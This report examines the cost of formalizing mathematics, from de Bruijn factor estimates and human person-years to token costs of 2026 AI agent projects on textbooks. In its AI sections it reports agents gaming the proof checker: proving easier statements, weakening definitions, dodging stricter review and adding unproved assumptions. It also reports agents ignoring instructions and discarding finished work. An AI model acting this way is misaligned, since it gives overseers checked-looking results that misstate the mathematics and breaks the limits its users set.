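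Metamath is a useful check on this explanation because its files contain every inference, with no proof search to fill gaps. They would be impractically long if names and lemmas did not greatly shorten them. Yet even by Carneiro's less favourable estimate, the factor for Dirichlet's theorem is about 20.

### Theorems with no short proof

Some theorems have enormous formal proofs no matter how well one chooses the lemmas. In a message quoted in Friedman's *length of proofs* (1998), the logician Martin Davis asked what this means for ordinary mathematics. He had in mind Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936, which concerns systems of arithmetic of increasing strength. The first system covers only numbers, the next adds sets of numbers, the one after that adds sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel stated that for any of these systems and any computable function f, however fast it grows, infinitely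 many theorems of the system have a shortest proof longer than f(m), where m is the length of the theorem's shortest proof in the next system up.

An example in Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, makes this less mysterious. For a large number N, one can write a sentence of Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers, that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in PA with fewer than N symbols". The argument then runs as follows:

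1. Suppose the sentence had such a short proof. PA could confirm by calculation that the proof exists, and so could refute the very sentence it had proved.
2. So if PA is consistent, there is no short proof, and the sentence is true.
3. PA can still prove the sentence by going through every string of fewer than N symbols, but if N is 10⁸⁰, nobody could ever write that proof down.
4. A stronger system that proves PA consistent can simply use steps 1 and 2, which take a page or so.

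Calude and Staiger also prove a general result about any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose theorems a computer can list. For every computable function f, infinitely many theorems S of the system have no proof shorter than f(|S|), where |S| is the length of the statement. Otherwise, a computer could decide whether any statement is a theorem by trying all proofs up to that length, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a procedure. Taking f(n) = n² shows that no constant N is large enough for every theorem to have a proof at most N times as long as its statement.

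This barely affects the de Bruijn factor, because Calude and Staiger compare the length of a proof with that of its statement, while the factor compares the length of a formal proof with that of an informal one. The odd-order theorem, that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, takes one line to state and about 250 pages to prove informally. Its formal proof is also long, but the ratio between the lengths of the two proofs is modest.

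Gödel's theorem is more relevant, since it could produce a short informal proof with no short formal counterpart. This can happen only if the informal proof uses a principle that the formal system lacks. Such cases need not be self-referential. Harvey Friedman has found statements about finite trees that have short proofs using infinite sets but impossibly long ones in weaker systems. The remedy is to formalize in a system strong enough for the argument, so that the formal proof can follow the informal one. For example, the logic of Isabelle/HOL was weaker than the set theory Džamonja and colleagues needed for their subject, so they added axioms for that set theory.

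Some ordinary theorems may still have a short informal proof whose formal version is very long for another reason. Colin (2015), in *603*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, says it is widely and reasonably believed that speed-up is less extreme for the theorems mathematicians mostly use, but that nobody seems to have made the idea precise. Worst-case theorems can't settle the question, so the evidence has to come from measurement.

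### The dispute over growth

Members of the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list have argued on and off about whether the factor grows since at least 1999. In December of that year, Friedman wrote that Mizar seemed to show "a linear phenomenon with manageable constant factor", though he was unsure about deep proofs. Rudnicki replied in *Length of formalizations* (2000) with a count for four pages of the handbook on continuous lattices that Wiedijk also used. The 2,000 words and symbols on those pages became 15,500 in Mizar, a factor of 7.8. About 4,500 of the 15,500 were for simple facts that the book uses without proof, and excluding them lowers the factor to 5.5. When Friedman asked about entire textbooks, Rudnicki pointed to van Benthem Jutting's translation of Landau.

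In the same thread, Bauer (2000) argued for "at most a constant blow-up". He proposed measuring the advice a person has to give the checker, since nobody would write complete formal proofs by hand. Isabelle's set theory then took up 493,115 characters, the size of a thick book, and covered everything from the axioms to cardinal arithmetic and Zorn's lemma. Bauer's main reason was that its hard theorems needed no more advice than its easy ones, though they did need well-chosen lemmas, as they would on paper. His claim rests more on his experience as a user than on measurement, because he had no informal text to compare with.

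Trybulec (2000), who created Mizar, called the blow-up factor a "somewhat misty concept". He preferred to compute what share of a library is definitions and theorem statements. It was 14% in Mizar and, by Bauer's figures, about 8% in Isabelle's set theory. This share is easy to calculate and needs no informal text for comparison, but a single average for a whole library can't show whether later proofs are longer than earlier ones.

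By contrast, the philosopher Neil Tennant in 2018 put the blow-up at "two or three orders of magnitude", even for the irrationality of √2, and feared it would be larger for Fermat's Last Theorem. Blanqui (2018) replied in *blow-up factor* that the factor was 4 or 5 for the odd-order theorem, whose proof went from about 250 pages to some 40,000 lines of Rocq.

The two may have meant different things by a formal proof. If Tennant's figure refers to scripts, it is plainly wrong for √2, where three sentences became 31 lines of Mizar. It is more plausible for complete proofs, because Mathlib's exported proofs have roughly fifty times as many lines as its scripts. A script four times as long as the informal text could therefore correspond to a complete proof 200 times as long, which is two orders of magnitude. But a large factor can still be constant, and Tennant gave no evidence that it rises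 with depth.

Two comparisons help show whether the factor grows with depth. The formal proof of the odd-order theorem follows two books, the second continuing from the first. By Blanqui's figures, the first book's 174 pages became 20,953 lines, or 120 a page, and the second's 154 pages became 19,741 lines, or 128 a page. The comparison is rough because the formalization did not use every page, but it makes explosive growth unlikely. Carneiro's two theorems come from one textbook. The prime number theorem, which fills the final chapter, has the lower factor, 7.7 against 19.9. He used the same estimate of bytes per page for both, so an error in that estimate would not change which factor is lower.

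These cases and van Benthem Jutting's five chapters suggest that the factor varies with the text and does not rise steadily as the mathematics builds up, but the sample is small and favourable. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and colleagues say they picked topics for which Isabelle already had some of the background. Trybulec (1999) warned that Mizar was an experiment and did not prove that all published mathematics can be formalized. The figures for the odd-order theorem also leave out the libraries on linear algebra, Galois theory and other subjects that the team had to build first.

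Page counts don't measure growth in computation. When a keynote speaker asked in 2016 whether formalization causes an exponential blow-up, Paulson answered that people generally find the increase tolerable. Chow (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, objected that a major proof may now include hundreds of hours of computation with commercial software. For such a proof, he argued, the important ratio compares the amount of computation in the original with the amount in a fully formal version. He also asked whether a theorem that cites the Kepler conjecture would require everyone to rerun its computer verification. If nobody reruns it, someone has to maintain a database of results that are trusted without rechecking.

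## How much human labour did formalization take before AI?

Few people who formalized mathematics kept a record of their hours. Jeremy Avigad and colleagues write in *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem* that it is hard to say precisely how long their formalization took. The evidence on labour is therefore mostly start and finish dates, and estimates by people who had done a lot of formalizing. Wiedijk made the most detailed estimate, for a library that did not yet exist.

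### The 140 person-years

In *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker* (2002), Wiedijk asked how much work it would take to build a library good enough for people to formalize new mathematics routinely. He thought it should contain whatever working mathematicians take for granted, and used the undergraduate curriculum as a guide. All six Dutch universities with a mathematics degree taught almost exactly the same 12 subjects. He guessed that a thorough textbook on each subject would have about 400 pages, with 3 kilobytes of text each, and assumed a de Bruijn factor of 4. He measured labour in person-years, or years of full-time work by one person.

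12 subjects × 400 pages × 3 KB = 14,400 KB of informal text

14,400 KB × 4 = 57,600 KB, or about 56 MB, of formal text

56 MB × 2.5 person-years per MB ≈ 140 person-years

Formalizing a single textbook comes to about 12 person-years of work. Wiedijk equated that with six doctorates, because he estimated that a doctoral student could spend about two years formalizing and would need the rest for tasks such as writing the thesis. The total excludes the work of building the proof assistant. Wiedijk hoped the number would discourage individuals and small groups from thinking they could do the job alone.

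The rate of 2.5 person-years per megabyte is halfway between 3, from a project in Nijmegen, and 2, from the Mizar library. The Nijmegen team wrote about 1 MB of formal text in roughly 3 person-years for the fundamental theorem of algebra, which says that every non-constant polynomial with complex coefficients has a complex root. An average Mizar article has 70 KB and takes about a month to write. Later revisions add half a month, a third of the total labour. A megabyte is nearly 15 such articles, or 22 months of work, which Wiedijk rounded to 2 person-years.

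Using the two rates separately gives totals of about 110 and 170 person-years. The other inputs are at least as uncertain, since the figure of 400 pages was a guess. Wiedijk pointed out that better proof assistants might lower the de Bruijn factor, while results that textbooks take for granted might raise the total.

### Effort per page

Dividing 140 person-years by 4,800 pages gives about 0.03 person-years per page. That is 1.5 calendar weeks, or 1.3 working weeks if a year has 45 working weeks.

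In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (2005), Barendregt and Wiedijk gave a simpler estimate, without supporting data, that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes one forty-hour working week. At that rate, the 4,800 pages would take about 107 person-years. This fits the "more than a hundred" that Wiedijk gives for the same library in *The QED manifesto revisited* (2007), although he cites his older calculation for that figure.

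Barendregt and Wiedijk also estimate that writing a good informal page takes about half a working day. Formalizing a page would then take ten times as long as writing it, though the formal text is only about four times the length. So a kilobyte of formal text takes roughly two and a half times as much work as a kilobyte of informal mathematics.

Caminati got a lower figure for his Mizar formalization of first-order logic, based on dated files instead of general experience. He wrote his first Mizar file in January 2010 and finished the last of his main theorems that November, 284 days later. That is half a week per page for the 80 textbook pages he used for comparison. The 284 days include weekends, idle periods and the time he spent learning Mizar, so the figure may be too high. But it also leaves out much of the work of reformulating the mathematics, which he did before writing the first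 file, and the 80 pages include exercises and historical notes, which lower the figure further.

Caminati's half week is a third of the 1.5 calendar weeks that Wiedijk's calculation implies. Part of the gap is because Caminati wrote about 9 KB of Mizar per textbook page, while Wiedijk assumed 12 KB. The rest is because Caminati spent less time on each kilobyte than Wiedijk's calculation allows. Caminati's dates work out to about 1.1 person-years per megabyte, which is close to the 1.2 that Wiedijk's figures give for Mizar articles before any revisions. Wiedijk's final figure is higher because he added the revisions and averaged in the slower Nijmegen project.

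### The large projects

The table covers six projects and Mathlib. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the start year and duration for the four colour theorem, and *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* (Knies) quotes Gonthier's recollection of how he worked on it. Gonthier later led the team that formalized the odd-order theorem. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues) describes that work. The dates for Flyspeck, the formalization of the Kepler conjecture, come from the official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, and the figures for labour and length come from *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024).

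The Liquid Tensor Experiment checked a theorem of Peter Scholze's at his suggestion, and Lee lists its dates and contributors. In 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns certain subsets of vector spaces. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, gives the current size of Mathlib and the funding for Kevin Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem. The table marks recollections and estimates. The other figures come from dates, lists of names or line counts. A dash means these accounts give no figure.

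| Project | People | Calendar time | Person-years | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem (Rocq) | Gonthier, "basically" on his own (recollection) | 5 years, from 2000 | – | – |
| Odd-order theorem (Rocq) | 15 authors | Over 6 years, May 2006 to September 2012 | – | Over 150,000, about 40,000 of them for the proof itself |
| Kepler conjecture (mainly HOL Light) | 22 authors | 11 years 7 months, January 2003 to August 2014 | About 20 (estimate) | About 500,000 |
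| Liquid Tensor Experiment (Lean) | 25 named contributors | 19 months, December 2020 to July 2022 | – | – |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (Lean) | Volunteers led by Tao | About 3 weeks, late 2023 | – | – |
| Mathlib (Lean) | Hundreds of contributors | Since 2017 | – | About 2.5 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Lean) | Led by Buzzard | 5 years of funding, from 2024 | – (grant of about £934,000) | – |

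Flyspeck has an estimate in person-years, but the labour for the other projects can't be calculated by multiplying people by years. Barendregt and Wiedijk mention that the Nijmegen project took three people two years. If it took 3 person-years of work, as Wiedijk says, they spent only about half their time on it. For the odd-order theorem, a notice from the French computer science laboratory LRI gives six years of almost full-time work, but not the number of people.

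Even the counts can be wrong or hard to compare. On the evening the odd-order proof was finished, Laurent Théry, a member of the team, emailed his colleagues that it had 170,000 lines, 15,000 definitions and 4,300 theorems. The published paper gives more than 150,000 lines, roughly 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems, so he probably swapped the definition and theorem counts. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which compares several of these projects, also warns that line counts are not comparable between proof assistants.

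Flyspeck took 20 person-years of work over eleven years, the equivalent of fewer than two people working full time. The informal proof is about 300 pages long, so each page took about three working weeks. That is only three times the textbook rule of one week per page, even though the 20 person-years also covered verifying three computer programs.

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, supposes that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as much effort as a textbook page. On that assumption, a 166-page paper would take 132,800 hours, or over 70 person-years, which is 20 working weeks a page. The large projects suggest that this is too high. If all 15 people credited with the odd-order proof had worked on it full time for six years, they would have spent 90 person-years on about 250 pages, or 16 working weeks a page. The real figure must be well below that,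 even including the libraries they built. But both teams worked from books that set out the proof carefully, and a terse paper with unfamiliar prerequisites could take more.

### Why labour does not follow length

If labour were proportional to length, one could predict it from file size. According to Barendregt and Wiedijk, the Isabelle proof of the prime number theorem takes up 998 KB in almost 30,000 lines, or about 34 bytes a line. If Flyspeck's lines were the same length, its scripts would total about 16 MB, and Wiedijk's rate would predict 40 person-years, twice Hales's estimate. That is fairly close for such a crude method, but for a single theorem the prediction can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

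While three people in Nijmegen were spending two years formalizing the fundamental theorem of algebra, John Harrison formalized it alone in HOL Light in a few days. Barendregt and Wiedijk concluded that the main reason for the difference was that Harrison already had an extensive library, while the Nijmegen team had to build one. They thought the team's choice of an intuitionistic proof, which does without the rule that every statement is either true or false, mattered less.

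A few lines of a textbook can take years to formalize when a prerequisite has not yet been formalized. A book on complex analysis may cover the Jordan curve theorem in a few lines. The theorem says that a closed curve in the plane that doesn't cross itself has an inside and an outside. Mizar users began formalizing it in 1992, and when Wiedijk wrote his note they had produced about 30 articles and still had not finished. He estimated the labour at around 4 person-years, apparently by allowing a month and a half per article. He thought they would probably have finished already if they had picked a more abstract proof.

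For newer mathematics, the missing material may include the concepts in the theorem. Min and colleagues point out that the Liquid Tensor team had to formalize substantial parts of condensed mathematics, a recent approach to combining algebra with topology, before they could state their theorem.

Choosing definitions takes a lot of time but adds few lines. Gonthier and colleagues report that the slowest part of their project was getting the basic and intermediate libraries right. For example, they had to decide how to represent a group. They treated most groups as subsets of one larger group and used its multiplication throughout, because giving every group its own type would have forced them to keep converting elements between types. This loses almost no generality, since any two groups fit inside their direct product. They created a new type only when a construction needed a new operation,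 as a quotient group does. They also reorganized the library after each batch of new material, which can take weeks without making a library any longer.

In Flyspeck, the choice of concepts also changed the informal proof. Hales's original argument of 1998 divides space into complicated pieces called decomposition stars. When he wrote this out in enough detail to formalize, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007, Christian Marchal introduced a different way to divide space. Hales rebuilt the proof around it, and the new text was much shorter, but it had more cases and needed longer computer calculations. Hales recalls asking himself each week whether revising the proof or formalizing the existing version would help the project more, and until shortly before the end he decided to revise. Much of his labour therefore went into reducing the number of lines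 that had to be written.

Formalizers also have to repair the sources they work from. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) reports that Hales's team found an incomplete argument in the published proof while preparing the text for formalization. Gonthier's team had to correct or rephrase a few arguments even though they were following books that streamlined the original proof. *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* (2025) describes a group of students who formalized a very early draft in 20,000 lines of Isabelle. They corrected minor bugs, dropped unnecessary assumptions and found that the argument relied on a lemma from the literature that they had overlooked. Some of this work may not belong in the cost of formalization, since a careful author or referee should have done it anyway.

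Hales writes that searching for existing theorems took up much of the time he spent composing scripts, and he recorded about ten thousand of his own searches. Coordinating a large group also takes effort. Flyspeck's main groups were in Munich, Pittsburgh and Hanoi, and they ended up with three subtly different libraries for lists: one from Isabelle, one from Rocq and HOL Light's own. Some of the Hanoi group's tactics had Vietnamese names. To keep the informal text in step with the scripts, the team labelled each lemma with a random seven-letter code that stayed the same when someone moved or rewrote the lemma. Hales says keeping the two aligned still took considerable effort.

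### How a library spreads the cost

Most of this labour doesn't have to be repeated if later projects can build on it. Almost 80% of the 150,000 lines in the odd-order project are background theory that other people can use. If labour were proportional to length, a second project with the same prerequisites would take about a fifth as much work. The real saving should be larger, because the libraries took the most time, according to Gonthier and colleagues.

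To be reusable, a library has to be more general than the original project requires. Apart from Harrison's contributions, the Flyspeck team stated most lemmas in the narrowest form that would do, avoided matrices and proved only a special case of the Jordan curve theorem. That made sense for a team with one theorem to prove, but Hales says the material would need more work before other projects could benefit from it. Sharing a library also creates continuing work. After Flyspeck was complete, Harrison changed how his analysis library handles limits, and the project's scripts then had to change too.

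In 2007, Wiedijk thought that nobody had worked out how to keep a library with many contributors well organized. The Mizar and Isabelle collections had many authors but no overall plan, while HOL Light's library was coherent but mainly the work of one person. He doubted that a "Wikipedia for formalized mathematics" would succeed. Mathlib, which began ten years later, has come much closer to one than he expected. It still lacks some undergraduate topics, as Min and colleagues note, and it also covers a good deal of graduate mathematics, so we can't judge from its size whether 140 person-years was a good estimate for the undergraduate part.

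Small changes to a finished formalization can take very little work. The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem includes an upper bound of 2K¹², where K measures how far the set is from being subspace-like, and a smaller exponent is better. The mathematician Liao later reduced the exponent to 11 by changing a constant in the proof from 1/9 to 1/8. Someone can make the same change in the formal version and see which steps fail. Lee says that updating the formalization seems to have been quite easy.

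Buzzard's plan for Fermat's Last Theorem shows how expensive prerequisites still looked in 2024. With five years of funding and Mathlib to build on, the project aimed only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians already knew in the 1980s. Proving those results formally would have been further work. (An AI system formalized the whole proof in 2026, with years of the grant still to run.)

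### What a blueprint does

A blueprint is a detailed plan for a formalization. It splits the proof into small lemmas and records which lemmas and definitions each one depends on. Hales's 2012 book *Dense Sphere Packings: A Blueprint for Formal Proofs* was the blueprint for Flyspeck.

Its main benefit is that many people can work at the same time. As soon as the team has settled the formal statement of lemma 12, one person can use it to prove lemma 40 while another is still proving lemma 12. In Lean, a `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. Contributors don't need to understand the whole argument, and they don't have to trust one another's work, because the proof assistant checks it. Hales likewise says of Flyspeck that any formal proof of a lemma moves the project forward, whoever writes it and wherever they are.

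Dividing a formalization among many people shortens the calendar time but doesn't necessarily reduce the labour. Twenty person-years of work would take 20 people about a year if they could divide it perfectly. The volunteers on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project, who had a blueprint and could use Mathlib, finished in about three weeks. The blueprint was only one reason for the speed, since their theorem had a much shorter proof than the Kepler conjecture.

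A blueprint takes expert time to write. Min and colleagues stress that it does not read like a textbook, because its writers have to break the argument into the smallest convenient lemmas and state them in nearly formal language. A blueprint can also contain mistakes. Barendregt and Wiedijk warn that when people write a formal outline first and fill in the proofs later, some of the statements often turn out to be unprovable. Everyone whose lemma depends on such a statement may then have to redo some work. Estimates of effort per page that count only time spent writing scripts omit this planning, which took up most of Hales's own time in Flyspeck.

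## What does it cost AI systems to formalize textbooks?

In 2026, AI systems began to formalize whole textbooks with little human help. The main expense is language models, which companies price by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Software can log every token, so the cost of a page is easier to calculate than when people did the work by hand.

Three projects give useful figures. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes how one AI agent, a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results, formalized a large part of a topology textbook. The other two projects come from Meta. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran about 30,000 agents on a combinatorics textbook. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied their system, AutoformBot, to 26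 textbooks.

### From a book to a checked library

AutoformBot divides the work among agents with different roles:

1. A model goes through the book and lists the definitions and theorems to formalize, called targets.
2. An agent called the orchestrator arranges the work by dependency. If theorem B uses definition A, nobody starts on B until A is finished.
3. A worker agent takes one item and its own copy of the project. It searches Mathlib for relevant material and writes a formal statement.
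4. The worker tries to prove the statement, runs Lean, reads the error messages and revises the script, for up to 250 turns.
5. If the worker fails, another agent reads the record of the attempt and writes notes for the next worker, such as code that almost worked and the correct names of library lemmas. It may also suggest splitting the item into smaller lemmas.
6. If Lean accepts the proof, a reviewer agent compares the formal statement with the book and either approves the work or sends it back with comments.
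7. The system rebuilds the shared project with the approved work included, and keeps the work only if everything still compiles. Further agents then check whether the book's theorem now has a proper proof, and create new tasks if it doesn't.

AI systems need to be able to retry. According to Rammal and colleagues, the leading models of early 2026 typically failed at their first attempt to write a 20-line proof of a standard fact, but succeeded with enough time and tools. They also measured how much feedback helps on 39 targets from Richard Stanley's notes on algebraic combinatorics. On a fixed token budget, the full system completed 77% of the targets. It completed 57% without records of failed attempts, 51% without the checks after merging, and 64% when the orchestrator could not revise its original plan.

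Gloeckle and colleagues used a similar but looser system. Some agents first wrote all the statements in a chapter, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Others then filled in the proofs in parallel, much as volunteers do with a blueprint. Agents recorded problems in a shared list, and other agents took them on.

### What the projects produced

Urban's setup was much simpler. His source was the 241 pages on general topology in James Munkres's textbook, and he used Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant with a small library. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running ChatGPT 5.2. Whenever it had been idle for a minute, a script prompted it to read a file of rules and continue. Urban estimates that this happened 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. One rule prohibited the agent from continually looking for easy lemmas. Urban added another rule after the agent threw away 9,000 lines of finished work.

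Between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, the agent wrote about 130,000 lines for $100, half the price of a $200 monthly subscription. Urban occasionally told it to finish a particular theorem. Much of the book still lacked complete proofs then, and Kaliszyk says in *Formal Proof with LLMs* (2026) that finishing it took a few months.

In *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, a later project, Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026) had agents formalize the same chapters in Isabelle, which has a much larger library and stronger automation. The agents proved all 806 results in 24 active days, writing 85,472 lines. In the second phase, people sent 129 messages by hand, 59 of them to stop the agent from doing something wrong.

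For the combinatorics project, Gloeckle and colleagues chose a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages by Darij Grinberg. Mathlib has the prerequisites for it but little of its content. The agents, all running Claude Opus 4.5, wrote about 130,000 lines of Lean and proved all 340 targets in a week. The researchers deliberately did not study the proofs, but they restarted the system several times, changed its instructions and had separate agents find out what was holding up the remaining theorems.

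The 26 books AutoformBot formalized are mostly lecture notes from MIT courses, and each took about a week. The library it produced, ATLAS, has over 45,000 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) and about 484,000 lines of code, not counting comments and blank lines. For some books nobody intervened, and for others people sent a few messages of general advice a day.

The system formalized 2,855 of the 4,007 targets, or 71%, according to language models that graded each formalization against the book. It did not finish any of the books. Rammal and colleagues stopped work on a book once each further success required far more computation than the last, so the 71% partly reflects how much computation they were willing to use.

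The number of tokens needed depends heavily on the model. On Stanley's notes, AutoformBot completed 92% of the targets with Claude Opus 4.6 and 46% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 1.2 billion tokens in each case. Gemini therefore used twice as many tokens per completed target, though its disadvantage in dollars is smaller if its tokens are cheaper.

### Cost per page and per line

Most of the money pays for text that the models read. At every turn, an agent processes its whole conversation again, including the files and error messages it has already seen. If each turn adds m tokens, an agent that takes T turns reads

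m + 2m + … + Tm = mT(T + 1)/2 tokens.

Conversations in the combinatorics project averaged 55 turns. If each turn adds m tokens and the agent rereads the whole conversation every turn, it processes 1,540m tokens for a conversation only 55m tokens long. Together, the agents read 83 billion tokens and wrote 561 million. At list prices this would cost about $430,000, including only $14,000 for output.

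Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price to reread text cached on an earlier turn, plus a fee for storing it. Gloeckle and colleagues had no record of how often their agents used the cache, so they estimated the saving by assuming that every agent was average and always found its earlier text there. Rereading then costs as much as 0.1 × 1,540m = 154m ordinary tokens, and reading and storing each token the first time costs as much as 3 × 55m = 165m. The total, 319m, is about a fifth of 1,540m, so the input costs about $86,000 and the whole project about $100,000. Applying the formula to each type of agent separately gives about $90,000. The true cost would be higher if agents often waited so long that their cached text expired.

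Rammal and colleagues report a total of 183 billion weighted tokens for the 26 books but don't give a price in dollars. They weight tokens by their usual relative prices, so a cached token counts as a tenth of an ordinary input token and an output token counts as five. The figures for the combinatorics project imply a price of $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.6 cost the same, the 26 books cost about $916,000.

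Urban recorded every hour what his agent's work would have cost at list prices. The total rose by about $890 over about three days. At that rate, the two weeks would have cost roughly $4,000.

| Project | Targets completed | Cost | Per page | Per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology in Megalodon, two weeks, price paid | Some | $100 | $0.40 | 0.08 cents |
| The same, list prices | Some | About $4,000 | $17 | 3 cents |
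| Topology in Isabelle, price paid | All | About $160 | $0.70 | 0.2 cents |
| The same, list prices | All | $8,895 | $37 | 10 cents |
| Combinatorics in Lean, list prices with caching | All | About $100,000 | $200 | 77 cents |
| 26 textbooks in Lean, list prices | 71% | About $916,000 | $224 | $1.89 |

The Megalodon project's per-page costs are too low because they were calculated by dividing two weeks' spending by the length of a book that took months to formalize. The price per line is a poor guide to value, since an agent can write many lines that a better proof would not need.

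By the old rule of one working week per page, $200 a page is equivalent to paying a person $5 an hour. Even without caching, the combinatorics book would cost $860 a page, or about $21 an hour. At a page a week, a person would need about 11 years to formalize its 500 pages, which took the agents a week.

Gloeckle and colleagues more cautiously say that their cost matches or undercuts that of a team of experts. They may have had faster experts in mind. An expert who formalized a page in an eight-hour day would match the machine's price at $25 an hour, which is not far below an ordinary salary.

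### What these prices leave out

Subscription prices leave out most of the cost of running the models. Bryant and colleagues paid about $160 for $8,895 worth of tokens, and the $8,895 covers only the second of the two models they used. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a library of formalized research in economics and computation, reports about $16,400 worth of tokens on a $200-a-month plan.

Urban wondered whether AI companies were selling subscriptions cheaply to win customers, or overcharging those who pay by the token. Outsiders can't tell, because they can't work out from either price what it costs a company to run the model. But subscriptions have usage limits, and Urban reached his in both weeks, so anyone formalizing hundreds of books would probably have to pay closer to the list price. His $100 also leaves out the previous month, when he worked out most of his instructions and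 the agent wrote its first 30,000 lines on cheaper plans.

Much of the $100,000 for the combinatorics book went to failed runs. About 53% of the tokens went to agents whose work was lost, mostly because of technical faults and restarts, and only 20% went to agents whose work made it into the project. Gloeckle and colleagues think that fixing such problems could make the system three to ten times cheaper with the same model, or $20 to $67 a page. None of these figures includes the salaries of the people who designed the systems.

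They also leave out most of the human work of checking that the formal statements match the book. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 1,438 statements from the combinatorics project with the original text, and it classified 18% as differing in meaning. Two of the researchers checked 20 of the model's classifications for another book and disagreed with two, both because the model had been too strict. The true share may therefore be somewhat below 18%.

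The completed topology book has similar problems. Its definition of a topology does not require open sets to lie inside the space, so {1} can count as an open set in the space {0}. Bryant and colleagues found that the theorems are still correct, because the theorems' other assumptions make up for the weak definitions, but anyone who reused the definitions elsewhere could make errors.

Fixing such problems can cost more than running the models. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), experts spent about six person-months on one textbook, giving feedback and rewriting roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. AutoformBot's token costs average about $35,000 a book, which is probably less than six months of an expert's salary and overheads. EconCSLib also describes human checking as the expensive part, and its author had not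 yet done it for the papers covered by the $16,400.

### Why some books cost far more than others

AutoformBot's cost averages $224 a page but ranges from $16 to about $1,400. The table shows costs for six of the books, calculated from their token counts at $5 per million tokens.

| Book | Pages | Targets completed | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to Functional Analysis | 176 | 94% | $16 |
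| Real Analysis | 92 | 99% | $32 |
| Theory of Probability | About 175 | 84% | $91 |
| Number Theory I | 318 | 80% | $243 |
| Algebraic Geometry I | 63 | 60% | $605 |
| Representations of Lie Groups | 161 | 40% | $1,409 |

Missing library material is probably the main reason some books cost so much more than others. Mathlib already covers real analysis thoroughly, so the agents needed only 2,224 lines for that book. They wrote 50,594 lines for the book on Lie groups, which used a quarter of all the tokens and was still less than half finished. Rammal and colleagues say that the hardest statements often needed background that neither Mathlib nor the book itself supplied. Each completed target cost about $341 in the algebraic geometry notes and $17 in the real analysis notes. That gap is as wide as the gap per page, so dense writing doesn't explain the difference.

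Meek and colleagues found the same pattern with a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject almost absent from Mathlib. Their agents fully proved only 84 of its 175 statements (48%).

A gap can be expensive even when the missing material appears later in the same book. In section 35, Munkres proves the Tietze extension theorem, which is about extending continuous functions from a closed set to the whole space. The proof uses facts about infinite sums of functions, but the book doesn't define the relevant notion of completeness until section 43. Urban's agent tried to avoid the problem by writing out the terms of the infinite sum one at a time. In almost four hours, it expanded the proof from 865 lines to 5,408 without getting closer to finishing it. It then formalized the prerequisites and moved them earlier in the file. The theorem took about 20 hours in all, or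 roughly $270 at the list prices Urban recorded.

Running many agents at once also leads to duplicated work. In the combinatorics project, agents in three different chapters each defined the same kind of partition. When the system detected this, one chapter had already built 8,000 lines on its own version, so the agents kept that version and proved it equivalent to the shared one. Agents also gave another construction, the Bender–Knuth involution, two different definitions, both wrong. Some agents proved the lemmas that held for these definitions and others found counterexamples to the rest, but for a while none of them fixed the definitions. Agents also used tokens on exercises and on theorems that the book only cites, despite instructions not to.

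Some agents write proofs that Lean accepts but that don't prove what the book says, for example by proving an easier statement or simplifying a difficult definition. This adds work because later proofs may rely on the faulty version, and other agents then have to find the fault and redo what depended on it. Stricter review helped, but Rammal and colleagues report that agents then found subtler ways around it. Reviewing and grading took about 16% of AutoformBot's computation. When mathematicians inspected its version of Stanley's notes, they found most of it solid, but the last two results relied on assumptions that the agents had added without proof.

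A larger library should make later books cheaper to formalize. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that mathematicians would need to formalize 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks before they could state most modern research theorems without first formalizing the background. At $100,000 a book, that would cost $100 million to $1 billion. The total could fall to $10 million if 1,000 books are enough and the hoped-for tenfold saving materializes. The books would also have to be compatible. AutoformBot formalized each of its 26 books separately, and Rammal and colleagues expect that people will have to help choose the order of future books and reconcile their conventions.

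## How much time and money did AI need for the largest theorems?

Formalizing a famous theorem can mean formalizing decades of literature, because its proof may cite anything published before it, whereas a textbook proves most of what its later chapters use. Between June and October 2026, AI systems formalized at least five major results, taking from 17 hours to 24 days each. The best documented case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long.

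### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether its model Claude could make progress on formalizing the theorem. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents finished the whole proof in 11 days, generating about six billion tokens. The agents ran on an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They proved about 30,300 theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib.

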